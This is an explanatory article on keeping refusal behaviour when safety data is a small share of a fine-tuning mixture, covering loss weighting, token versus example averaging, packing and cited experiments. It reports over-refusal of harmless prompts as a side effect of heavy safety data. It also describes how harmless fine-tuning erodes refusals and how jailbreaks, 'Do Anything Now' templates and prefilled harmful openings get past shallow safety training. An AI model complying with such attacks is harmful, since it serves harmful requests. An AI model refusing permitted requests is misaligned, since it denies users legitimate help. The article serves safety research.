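# Keeping safety behaviour when safety data is a small part of a fine-tuning mixture

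## What a fine-tuning mixture is and how safety behaviour is lost in it

A fine-tuning mixture is a set of examples from several sources that developers use to further train a pretrained language model. Most of it is usually capability data, which teaches skills such as mathematics, code, chat or instruction following. A smaller part is safety data, which teaches safe behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request or answering a sensitive one with care. The safety share is the fraction of the mixture that is safety data. Both kinds of data change the same parameters, so training that improves a skill can also weaken the model's refusals.

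### Training stages and terms

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that developers set by training in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model is fluent but does not reliably follow or refuse instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on prompts paired with good responses. Preference training uses two responses to each prompt and makes the one a judge preferred more probable relative to the other. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs directly instead of first building a separate model to score responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and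 training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For SFT, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, write it as

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the response, and p is the probability that the model gives to that token. The gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Training software computes the gradient on a batch, a small group of examples, and moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the length of that step. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

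*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) released the data, code and settings for a family of models that went through all of these stages, starting from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1. The SFT stage for the 8-billion-parameter model ran for two epochs over 939,344 examples in batches of 128, or about 14,700 steps, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶.

### The mixture loss

Number the sources of a mixture i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let Lᵢ be the average loss on source i and pᵢ the weight of that source, with the weights adding up to one. The loss of the whole mixture is then

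L = Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ

*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) sets up pretraining equivalently, treating each source's weight as the probability that the next training sequence comes from it. With one safety set and one task set, the formula becomes ρ times the safety loss plus (1 − ρ) times the task loss. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) uses this objective to fine-tune a medical model. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so an average training step follows Σᵢ pᵢ gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient on source i. A source with a weight of 0.1 therefore adds, on average, a tenth of its gradient to each step.

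In ordinary training, pᵢ sets both how much of a source enters training and how strongly errors on that source move the parameters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, separated these effects while pretraining a model of 1.5 billion parameters. They kept the data fixed at seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics and doubled the weight of the mathematics loss relative to the knowledge loss. The score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 27.67 to 38.59, and the score on the knowledge test MMLU rose slightly, from 31.40 to 32.27. The experiment included no safety data, so it supports a separate weight for safety only by analogy.

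Lambert and colleagues sum the loss over all tokens, so a long response has more influence than a short one and pᵢ is a share of tokens. If the training code instead averages the loss within each example first, every example has equal influence and pᵢ is a share of examples.

### Tülu 3 as a concrete mixture

Adding up the data table that Lambert and colleagues published gives the following composition for the SFT stage.

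| Category | Examples | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 35.6% |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15.1% |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12.4% |
| Safety and non-compliance | 110,983 | 11.8% |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 11.2% |
| Multilingual | 100,000 | 10.6% |
| Precise instruction following | 29,980 | 3.2% |
| Total | 939,344 | |

The safety category has three sources: 50,000 examples from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from WildGuardMix and 10,983 from CoCoNot. Together they make up 11.8% of the mixture's examples, or about 15 in a batch of 128. Outright refusals of harmful requests make up a smaller share, because the category also contains harmless prompts and requests that a model should decline for other reasons, such as being incomplete or having no determinate answer.

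Mathematics supplies 40% of the examples in six of these categories, excluding the multilingual data, but *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and Xing, 2025) puts it at around half of the tokens in the same six.

When Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8B model without the safety data, its average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7. None of the eleven other scores moved by more than two points, and their mean dropped by about half a point. Mathematics rose slightly, while code and reading comprehension fell slightly. Lambert and colleagues conclude that safety data is "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that it has little effect on other skills. The ablation supports this for a safety share near 12% on one model size, but doesn't show what happens at 1% or 40%. The model trained without dedicated safety data still showed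 considerable safety behaviour, scoring close to the 75.2 that Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored on the same tests.

### Harmless data and the erosion of refusals

Tülu 3 began from a pretrained model, but many developers start from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it on their own harmless data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this was unsafe, although many developers at the time thought it was safe. They trained two chat models for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 prohibited categories, and had GPT-4 grade the responses from 1 to 5. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils, measured here as the share of responses graded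 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes: the model forgets its earlier safety training, or being helpful conflicts with being harmless. They did not run experiments to distinguish them.

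The finding has held up on newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used five harmless datasets to produce 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138. The effect depended heavily on the dataset. In the main set of seven models, with three runs per model on each dataset, compliance rose by at least that much in all 21 runs with Alpaca, 18 with Dolly and 15 with a set of coding instructions. It almost never did with mathematics problems (GSM8K) or medical exam questions. The exception was GSM8K on OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. When asked how to rob a bank, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a numbered plan after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples but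 still refused after training on the same number of GSM8K examples.

That result covers plainly worded requests. Vennemeyer and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on GSM8K and tested it with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request or try to get the model to ignore its rules. Under SFT, the jailbreaks succeeded more often as training approached 400,000 tokens. A dataset that looks harmless when tested with plain requests can therefore still make a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

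### Dilution, forgetting and opposition

A short calculation separates the ways in which a mixture can lose safety. Take one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η. Let pₛ be the weight of the safety data, gₛ its gradient and Lₛ its loss. To a first approximation,

change in Lₛ ≈ −η ( pₛ |gₛ|² + Σ pᵢ gₛ·gᵢ )

where the sum runs over the capability sources. The term pₛ |gₛ|² is the push from the safety data itself. Each product gₛ·gᵢ is positive if a step that helps source i also helps safety, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it hurts. Modern optimisers rescale the gradient, so for them the formula is only a guide.

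Dilution is the weakening of a safety behaviour because capability data outweighs safety data in the same run. In dilution, pₛ is small and the products are close to zero, so the safety loss still falls, but slowly. With Tülu 3's safety share, it would fall at roughly 12% of its speed in a batch of only safety data, ignoring the difference between examples and tokens. The run may then end before the behaviour is firmly established. The remedy is to raise pₛ by adding safety examples, drawing the existing ones more often or weighting their loss more heavily.

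Raising pₛ is not always enough. Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into Alpaca and repeated the GPT-3.5 Turbo run. Harmful compliance was 31.8% without safety examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, which is still four times the original model's 5.5%. If dilution were the only problem, doubling the safety data from 500 to 1,000 examples should have helped. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original model had learned something from reinforcement learning that SFT examples alone may not restore.

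Forgetting is the loss of a behaviour learned earlier when later training leaves it out. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats safety training as a first task and the user's fine-tuning as a second, which minimises only the loss on the user's data. In the formula, pₛ is then zero, so no term corrects the model if it drifts from safe behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured this drift over three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Averaged over all six task orders, harmful compliance rose from 5.8% to 33.5% on Llama-3-8B and from 52.1% to 68.7% on Mistral-7B. The result depended on the order. On Llama, compliance was 10.4% after the science questions when they came first, but averaged 47.7% after them when they came last.

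Tülu 3's later stages provide weaker evidence of the same effect. The 8B model's safety average fell from 87.2 to 85.5 during reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction following, which included no safety tasks, but the 405B model gained about a point in that stage. The 8B model's earlier drop, from 93.1 to 87.2 during DPO, is harder to attribute to forgetting because safety prompts made up about 15% of the pool of preference prompts.

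A model can lose safety behaviour even when the capability examples don't work against safety. A model that refuses reliably is near a minimum of its safety loss, where gₛ is almost zero and the formula predicts hardly any change. But the steps add up, and moving far enough from the minimum raises the loss in most directions. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. Randomly chosen examples raised harmful compliance from 6.2% to about 76%. Examples picked because their gradients conflicted least with safety still raised it to 52.7%.

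Fine-tuned models lose the safety behaviour but seem to keep the underlying distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of each original chat model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifiers still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in all 138 models. Just before the response begins, however, the activations for harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side. This fits with how little safety data can be needed to restore the behaviour. Guo and colleagues brought harmful compliance back to 0% with 10 safety examples after the 100-example run, and with 50 after a run of 5,000.

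The remedy for forgetting is to put safety data back into the later run, which is called replay, or to limit how far that run changes the model. Guo and colleagues tried the second remedy with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. This delayed the loss of safety behaviour but did not prevent it. Harmful compliance was 2.4% after 100 Alpaca examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

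In opposition, the capability examples themselves push the model towards compliance, so gₛ·gᵢ is negative. Even a small negative value can cancel the effect of a substantial safety share. Suppose all gradients have the same length and the cosine between the capability and safety gradients is −0.2. At a safety share of 11.8%, the bracket in the formula is 0.118 − 0.882 × 0.2, or about −0.06, so the safety loss rises despite the safety data. The share would have to exceed one sixth for the loss to fall.

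*Concept Influence* (2026) reports the results of training Qwen2-7B, a base model without a separate safety stage, on ordinary English conversations from the OASST1 collection. The model's score for instruction following and chat rose from 38 to 67, and its score for malicious behaviour rose from about 0.5 to 2.3. Neither dilution nor forgetting explains the rise in malicious behaviour well, because the run had no safety data to dilute and the model had no earlier safety training to forget. Part of the rise may reflect the model becoming better able to do what people asked.

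Tülu 3's other ablations weakly support the same conclusion. Removing the 100,000 WildChat conversations, which come from real users, raised the safety average from 93.1 to 95.2 and the safety share to 13.2% of examples. Removing the mathematics data would have raised the share further, to about 18% if all the mathematics sources were removed, yet the safety average rose only to 93.5. The content of the chat data therefore seems to affect safety more than its share of the mixture does, although a gap of under two points between single runs is thin evidence. However, removing WildChat also lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, from 12.4 to 7.5.

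Adding safety data can outweigh the opposition from capability examples, but it makes safety data a larger share of the mixture and may make the model refuse harmless requests. A more direct remedy is to find the capability examples responsible and remove or rewrite them, as later researchers did in a filtered version of Tülu 3. Another is to alter the gradients so that a step for one source no longer undoes the other. Selecting examples does not always help. When Guo and colleagues used a second published method to choose low-conflict examples, a version of Llama that had received 10,000 extra safety examples had a harmful compliance rate of 70.6%, compared with 63.4% when the examples were chosen at random.

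## Measuring how much of the training signal is safety data

Suppose a developer mixes 1,000 refusals of 60 trained tokens each with 99,000 capability examples of 600 trained tokens each. Trained tokens are those whose prediction error enters the loss, usually the response tokens but not the prompt tokens. Safety data makes up 1% of the examples but only 0.1% of the trained tokens (60,000 of 59.46 million). Once the model has learned the refusals, they may supply less than 0.01% of the gradient. A safety percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it refers to examples, trained tokens or the gradient.

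Real datasets differ in response length by similar factors. *LESS* (2024), a method for choosing fine-tuning examples, used training data from four datasets. FLAN V2, a collection of language tasks with answers averaging 31 tokens, supplied 37% of the examples but only 14% of the response tokens. Conversations from Open Assistant, with responses averaging 213 tokens, supplied 21% of the examples and 55% of the response tokens. Safety responses aren't always short, because some developers now put a reasoning trace before each refusal. This narrows the gap unless the capability responses have longer traces.

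### Averaging by token or by example

Training software has to reduce all the token losses in a batch to one number. Let the batch contain B responses, let response i have nᵢ trained tokens, and let ℓᵢₜ be the loss on its t-th token. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on training a model of that name, gives the two usual formulas:

Token average: L = (Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ) / (Σᵢ nᵢ)

Example average: L = (1/B) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

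*Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report on a model for images and text, covers both with a single exponent α. It averages the loss within each example and then gives example i a weight proportional to nᵢ^α. Setting α to 1 gives the token average and setting it to 0 gives the example average. If the mixture has S safety examples of s tokens and C capability examples of c tokens, the safety share of the loss weight is

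S·s^α / (S·s^α + C·c^α)

For the example mixture, this gives:

| Averaging | Safety share of loss weight | Weight of a safety token relative to a capability token |
|---|---|---|
| By token (α = 1) | 0.10% | 1 |
| By square root of length (α = ½) | 0.32% | 3.2 |
| By example (α = 0) | 1.0% | 10 |

Switching from the token average to the example average therefore raises the safety share tenfold without changing the data. Summing the losses without dividing, as Lambert and colleagues did for Tülu 3, gives the same share as the token average. The drawback of summing, according to *Hierarchical Balance Packing* (2025), is that the gradient grows disproportionately as sequences get longer.

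NVIDIA's developers found that a single stage of fine-tuning made their model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. They restored those tasks and kept the reasoning ability by splitting the training into a first stage with the token average and a second with the example average. The second stage also used longer sequences and smaller batches, so the averaging may not explain the whole recovery. *LongWriter* (2024) reports the opposite problem in models meant to write more than 10,000 words at a time. They did worse on long outputs with the example average, which gives each token of a long response very little weight. Refusals are short, so the example average should favour them, but neither experiment measured refusals.

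Many developers choose between averaging the loss over tokens and averaging it over examples without knowing it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes two runs that differ only in the line of code that averages the loss. One drifts towards concise answers and the other towards rambling ones. The difference may be hard to see in the loss value. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) works through a batch with one response of five tokens and one of ten, whose token losses add up to 14 and 19. The token average is 2.2 and the example average is 2.35, but the short response accounts for 42% of the first and 60% of the second.

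### How packing, accumulation and sorting change the share

Even a developer who has chosen an average may not get it, because training software splits and combines examples to save time and memory.

Packing joins several examples into one long sequence so that the processor wastes less work on padding. If the software averages the loss over the trained tokens in each pack and then over the packs, a refusal's weight depends on the other examples in its pack. Next to six capability responses of 600 tokens each, a 60-token refusal has 1.6% of the pack's weight. Next to a long document and a 60-token answer about it, the same refusal has 50%, about thirty times as much. *LongAlign* (2024) corrects this by multiplying each token's loss by K/(MN), where K and M are the numbers of packs and examples in the batch, and N is the number of trained tokens in that token's example. The K cancels when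 the software averages over packs, so every example has equal weight.

When a batch is too large for memory, gradient accumulation splits it into parts, computes a gradient on each part and adds the gradients together before taking a step. The result is wrong if the software divides each part's loss by that part's own token count. With one example per part, this turns the token average into an example average, and the safety share of the example mixture rises from 0.1% to 1%. The error shrinks with larger parts. If a batch of 32 with one refusal is split into four parts of eight, the refusal would have a weight of 0.35% instead of 0.32%.

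Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, traced the error by removing the division. The loss curves with and without accumulation then matched, so the denominator was at fault. The fix is to divide by the total number of tokens across all the parts. According to the *Transformers documentation*, Hugging Face's widely used library does this for a custom loss function only if the function includes an argument for the total count. Otherwise it divides by the number of parts. A developer who writes a custom loss to give safety data more weight could therefore reintroduce the error by omitting that argument.

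Sorting examples by length has a similar effect. In a token average, each token's loss is divided by the number of tokens in its batch, so tokens in a batch of short examples count for more. If sorting grouped all 1,000 refusals in the example mixture into batches of 128, they would fill about 8 of the 782 batches in an epoch. Those 8 steps would follow only the safety gradient, and the rest would contain no safety data. Over the epoch, the safety share would be about 1%, even though the code computes a token average.

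*Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) shows that such shifts can change results. The experiments compared speech models trained on shuffled batches with models trained on batches grouped by length in the first epoch. Grouping appeared to improve perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.175. Dividing the loss by a fixed number instead of the batch's token count removed this improvement, and grouping then did worse by a statistically insignificant 0.024. The original improvement seems to have come largely from the change in token weights.

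### The gradient of a learned refusal

The loss weight says how strongly an error on safety data would count. The gradient also depends on how large the error is. With pₛ and gₛ again as the weight and gradient of the safety data, and gᵣ as the gradient on the rest of the mixture, the safety share of the gradient is

pₛ|gₛ| / ( pₛ|gₛ| + (1 − pₛ)|gᵣ| )

This compares sizes and ignores whether the two gradients point the same way.

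The size of the error follows from the last step of the network. At each position, the model computes a score zᵥ for every token v in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, pᵥ = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ). If the correct token is y, the loss is

ℓ = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

Differentiate this with respect to zᵥ. The first term gives −1 if v is the correct token and 0 otherwise. The second gives exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ), which is pᵥ. So

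∂ℓ/∂zᵥ = pᵥ − tᵥ

where tᵥ, the target probability, is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The output gradient is therefore the predicted probability minus the target probability. For the correct token it is −(1 − p_y), and over all the other tokens it adds up to 1 − p_y. When the model is nearly certain of the correct token, almost nothing is left to pass back through the network.

Suppose the model gives the correct token of a capability response a probability of 0.6 on average, so that 1 − p_y is 0.4. Under the token average, the refusals in the example mixture then have these shares of the total output gradient:

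| Probability of each refusal token | Safety share of output gradient |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (early in training) | 0.20% |
| 0.5 | 0.13% |
| 0.9 | 0.025% |
| 0.99 (well learned) | 0.0025% |

At a probability of 0.99, safety data's share of the gradient is 400 times smaller than its share of the examples. If capability training then pushes the probability down to 0.9, the safety gradient grows tenfold. Safety data therefore counteracts the weakening of refusals only after they have weakened somewhat. The safety gradient also depends only on the prompts in the mixture, so if the model has memorised those refusals, it can start refusing new harmful requests less reliably while the gradient stays close to zero.

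Each parameter's gradient combines the output gradient with the sensitivity of each score to that parameter, so it need not shrink in proportion to the output gradient. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) measured the parameter gradients of individual tokens during preference training. Most tokens had very small gradients and a few had very large ones. Gradient size fell strongly as the model's probability for the token rose. The data were general preference pairs, so the result supports the argument about refusals but does not test it directly.

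Response length has a smaller effect in the opposite direction. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) found that, for answers to mathematics problems, the size of a response's token-averaged gradient falls roughly as 1/log T, where T is the response's length. If that held for the example mixture, a refusal's averaged gradient would be about 1.6 times as large as a capability response's, which would raise the safety share from 0.10% to 0.16%. *LESS* also found that longer responses had smaller gradients across its instruction datasets.

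### Where in a response the safety signal lies

Some tokens in a refusal matter more than others. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the positions where a safer model would behave differently. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, 500 harmful prompts, half plain and half adversarial, and recorded its responses. Their "teacher" was the same model with an added instruction to refuse. At each position in the recorded responses, they compared the teacher's next-token probabilities with the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averaged over both directions. The KL divergence of q from p is Σᵥ pᵥ log(pᵥ/qᵥ), which is zero when p and q are identical.

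The divergence peaked within the first 10 response tokens and decayed after about position 30. It was especially large at words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here", and at formatting marks such as bold markers. Ordinary SFT on the model's own safe responses reduced the divergence at several of the opening words but left it elevated at many positions, including the first ones. Fu and colleagues conclude that a uniform loss dilutes the signal from the tokens that determine whether the model refuses or complies.

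In the example mixture, the first 10 tokens of each refusal add up to 10,000 trained tokens, about one in 6,000. They get 0.017% of the loss weight under the token average and 0.17% under the example average. If the model is still unsure how to begin a refusal, though, these tokens have larger gradients than the predictable ones after them, so SFT already concentrates on them to some extent even with uniform weights.

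Averages can also hide a failure at the start of a refusal. Suppose the model gives every token of a 60-token refusal a probability of 0.99, and further training lowers the first token's probability to 0.5. The model may now begin to comply about half the time, but the refusal's average loss rises only from 0.010 to 0.021, and its total output gradient less than doubles.

Later tokens may still matter despite the early peak. Fu and colleagues measured the teacher on responses that the original model had written, many of them harmful. After 30 tokens of a harmful answer, the teacher may continue it, and the divergence would be small because the teacher is no longer safe. Earlier work treats the concentration at the start as a weakness. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few output tokens, which leaves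 models open to attacks that get past them. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence between the safety-trained and base models fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones. When an attacker supplied the first four tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model continued it in 47.5% of cases.

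Bach and colleagues attribute the pattern to gradients that weaken at later positions. A simpler cause may also contribute. Once a refusal has begun, the remaining tokens are easy to predict, so their output gradients are small. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method that trains models to reason about safety, avoided the pattern. It produced a high divergence from the base model throughout responses to safety prompts and a low one on general prompts.

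Weighting all tokens equally therefore suits the safety signal poorly, but these findings support different corrections. Extra weight on the first tokens would strengthen the initial refusal. Training on responses that recover from a harmful beginning would add a signal at later positions, where ordinary refusals have almost none. *SafeSteer* (2026) instead restricts its safety loss to a small set of vocabulary tokens associated with refusing, so that training disturbs other tokens less.

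### Logging the three shares

A training run can record all three shares at modest cost.

1. Before the run, compute the gradient of one batch with and without gradient accumulation, and again with and without packing. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the software is changing the weights.
2. Label every trained token with its source and keep the labels through packing and batching.
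3. At each step, count the examples and trained tokens from each source across all parts of the batch and all processors. Also add up the factors by which the code multiplies each token's loss. The safety fraction of that sum is the loss weight pₛ that the run really applies. Sum these figures over about 100 steps before taking ratios, because with randomly drawn batches of 128, about 28% of batches from the example mixture contain no refusal.
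4. Record the average of 1 − p_y for safety and capability tokens, with the first 10 tokens of each safety response separate from the rest. The model has already computed these probabilities, so this adds almost no work.
5. Every 50 to 100 steps, compute the gradient on 128 safety examples and 128 capability examples held out of training, using the same averaging as the run. Insert their sizes and the logged pₛ into the formula for the gradient share. Use sets of equal size, because sampling noise inflates the gradient of a small set. For a model of 1 billion parameters, *In Good GRACEs* reports about 10 minutes on one H100 processor to compute gradients for 2,048 responses, so 256 responses should take one or two minutes.

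## How many safety examples are needed, and whether count or proportion matters

Suppose a developer finds that 1,000 safety examples are enough for a mixture with 20,000 capability examples, and the capability data then grows to 200,000. If the count matters, 1,000 will still be enough, but if the proportion matters, the developer needs 10,000. Most experiments can't separate the two effects, because they add safety data to a fixed amount of capability data, which raises both the count and the proportion. They do show roughly how much safety data has an effect, and on which requests.

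### The first few hundred examples

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 examples from Alpaca. They started from questions that Anthropic had collected by paying people to provoke a model into harmful responses. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the questions as instructions and wrote safe responses, mostly refusals, which the researchers checked by hand. They trained the base models LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B with LoRA for four epochs.

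When fine-tuned without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that Bianchi and colleagues reviewed. Harm scores from a trained classifier began to fall with 100 safety examples (0.5% of all examples). The researchers judged 500 to 1,000 safety examples (2.4% to 4.8%) enough to reduce harm substantially. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

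Adding too many safety examples led to over-refusal. With 2,000 (9.1%), the model wrongly refused or objected to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. That was only two to four times the number that had been enough for safety. The range may be this narrow only when the safety set is made up almost entirely of refusals. The tests used direct requests and no jailbreaks. Bianchi and colleagues saw similar patterns in the 13-billion-parameter model, but did not establish whether the number of examples needed for a given level of safety changes with model size.

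### Larger amounts and harder requests

Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, extended the range to tens of thousands of examples. They built WildJailbreak, which later supplied 50,000 examples to Tülu 3. About half of its prompts are harmful, and the rest are harmless prompts that resemble them. Both halves include plain prompts and elaborate, jailbreak-style ones. In one series of runs, they fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 7B for two epochs on 150,000 general examples, filtered to remove refusals, plus different amounts of WildJailbreak.

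| Safety examples | Safety share of examples | Compliance with plain harmful requests (HarmBench) | Compliance with WildJailbreak jailbreaks | Compliance with "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks | Refusal of harmless jailbreak-style prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 55.3% | 72.5% | 74.7% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 1.3% | 14.4% | 9.5% | 33.7% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 6.3% | 14.4% | 6.0% | 24.7% | 3.6% |
| 20,000 | 11.8% | 13.1% | 4.6% | 23.0% | 3.6% |
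| 40,000 | 21.1% | 12.2% | 4.5% | 12.3% | 2.4% |
| 60,000 | 28.6% | 10.3% | 2.3% | 14.3% | 3.2% |

The first 2,000 examples cut compliance with plain requests by about three quarters, and the next 58,000 lowered it by only four percentage points. Requests for copyrighted text accounted for much of the remaining compliance. At 60,000 examples, the model still complied with 30.0% of them, compared with 2.5% of the standard harmful requests. Compliance with "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which are templates that people share online, kept falling until about 40,000 examples.

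Over-refusal fell as safety data was added, whereas it rose in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment. The model refused 8.8% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts with 2,000 safety examples and 3.2% with 60,000, probably because half of the added examples were harmless prompts with helpful answers. General ability was again almost unaffected. The model's win rate on the chat test AlpacaEval was 73.2% without safety data and 73.0% with 60,000 examples.

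A large number of safety examples did not make up for missing types of request. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with 60,000 safety prompts, all of them plain, still complied with 57.0% of WildJailbreak jailbreaks, compared with 10.8% for a model trained with 2,000 safety prompts that were all jailbreak-style.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found a similar limit in a model already trained to refuse harmful requests. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for six epochs on the GSM8K mathematics problems and for one epoch on 2,483 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' collection. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, so safety data made up 25% of the distinct examples but about 5% of the training examples counting repeats. The safety examples were mostly one-sentence, direct requests for help with something harmful.

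The DirectHarm4 test has 400 requests of the same kind. The GSM-Danger test has 100 prompts that begin like a mathematics problem and end by asking for a social media post encouraging something dangerous, such as drunk driving. Lyu and colleagues repeated the training with three prompt templates, the fixed text that surrounds each user's request. The table gives harmful compliance when training and testing used the same template.

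| Test | Template | Original model | GSM8K only | GSM8K and safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectHarm4 | Plain chat | 2.75% | 11.00% | 0.25% |
| DirectHarm4 | Alpaca | 4.75% | 46.42% | 1.25% |
| DirectHarm4 | Chat with safety prompt | 0.75% | 15.75% | 2.50% |
| GSM-Danger | Plain chat | 4% | 22% | 14% |
| GSM-Danger | Alpaca | 4% | 41% | 13% |
| GSM-Danger | Chat with safety prompt | 0% | 38% | 12% |

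After fine-tuning with 2,483 safety examples, the model was about as safe as the original, or safer, on direct requests. On disguised requests, it still complied 12% to 14% of the time, well above the original model's rate. A developer who tested only direct requests would have concluded that 2,483 examples were enough.

### Differences between models and training methods

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of safety data used in preference training (DPO) on four chat models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each training pair matched a safe response with an unsafe one that the model itself had given, and the tests used topics and jailbreak styles that were absent from training. Most of the improvement came within the first 2,000 pairs, except in Qwen-2.5-7B, which improved roughly in proportion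 to the amount of data.

The number of pairs that caused over-refusal varied much more across models. Llama-3.1-70B refused over 20% of harmless test prompts after close to 4,000 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of a broad set of harmless prompts and up to 70% of a harder set, but only after 50,000 pairs. Qwen-2.5-72B showed no comparable rise even at 100,000. An upper limit found on one model may therefore be wrong by a factor of 25 or more on another.

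The training method matters too. Fu and colleagues compared two methods on the same prompts. The first was SFT on safe responses the model had written in advance. In the second, the model wrote new responses during training, and a frozen copy of it, given a safety instruction, supplied target probabilities for every token. Averaged over five models, harmful compliance was 4.7 points lower with the second method, which also did better across different training-set sizes. On Qwen3-1.7B, harmful compliance was 3.9% with the second method and 13.8% with SFT, but over-refusal was higher with the second method, at 11.9% compared with 4.6%. On Qwen3-8B, the largest Qwen model in the comparison, SFT was slightly safer.

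### Comparing equal counts with equal shares

Jiang and colleagues ran a second series with the full 300,000 general examples. Across the two series, some pairs of runs have the same proportion of safety examples but different counts, and others have the same count but different proportions, though they did not present the second series as a test of count against proportion.

| Safety examples | General examples | Safety share of examples | Compliance with plain requests | Compliance with WildJailbreak jailbreaks |
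|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 150,000 | 6.3% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| 20,000 | 300,000 | 6.3% | 15.0% | 4.3% |
| 20,000 | 150,000 | 11.8% | 13.1% | 4.6% |
| 40,000 | 300,000 | 11.8% | 14.0% | 3.5% |
| 40,000 | 150,000 | 21.1% | 12.2% | 4.5% |
| 80,000 | 300,000 | 21.1% | 11.6% | 2.5% |
| 60,000 | 150,000 | 28.6% | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| 120,000 | 300,000 | 28.6% | 11.9% | 2.6% |

Compliance with jailbreaks depended more on the number of safety examples than on their share of the mixture. Doubling the general data nearly halved the safety share without raising compliance, which went from 4.6% to 4.3% with 20,000 safety examples and from 4.5% to 3.5% with 40,000. Doubling the number of safety examples at a constant share lowered compliance in three of the four comparisons.

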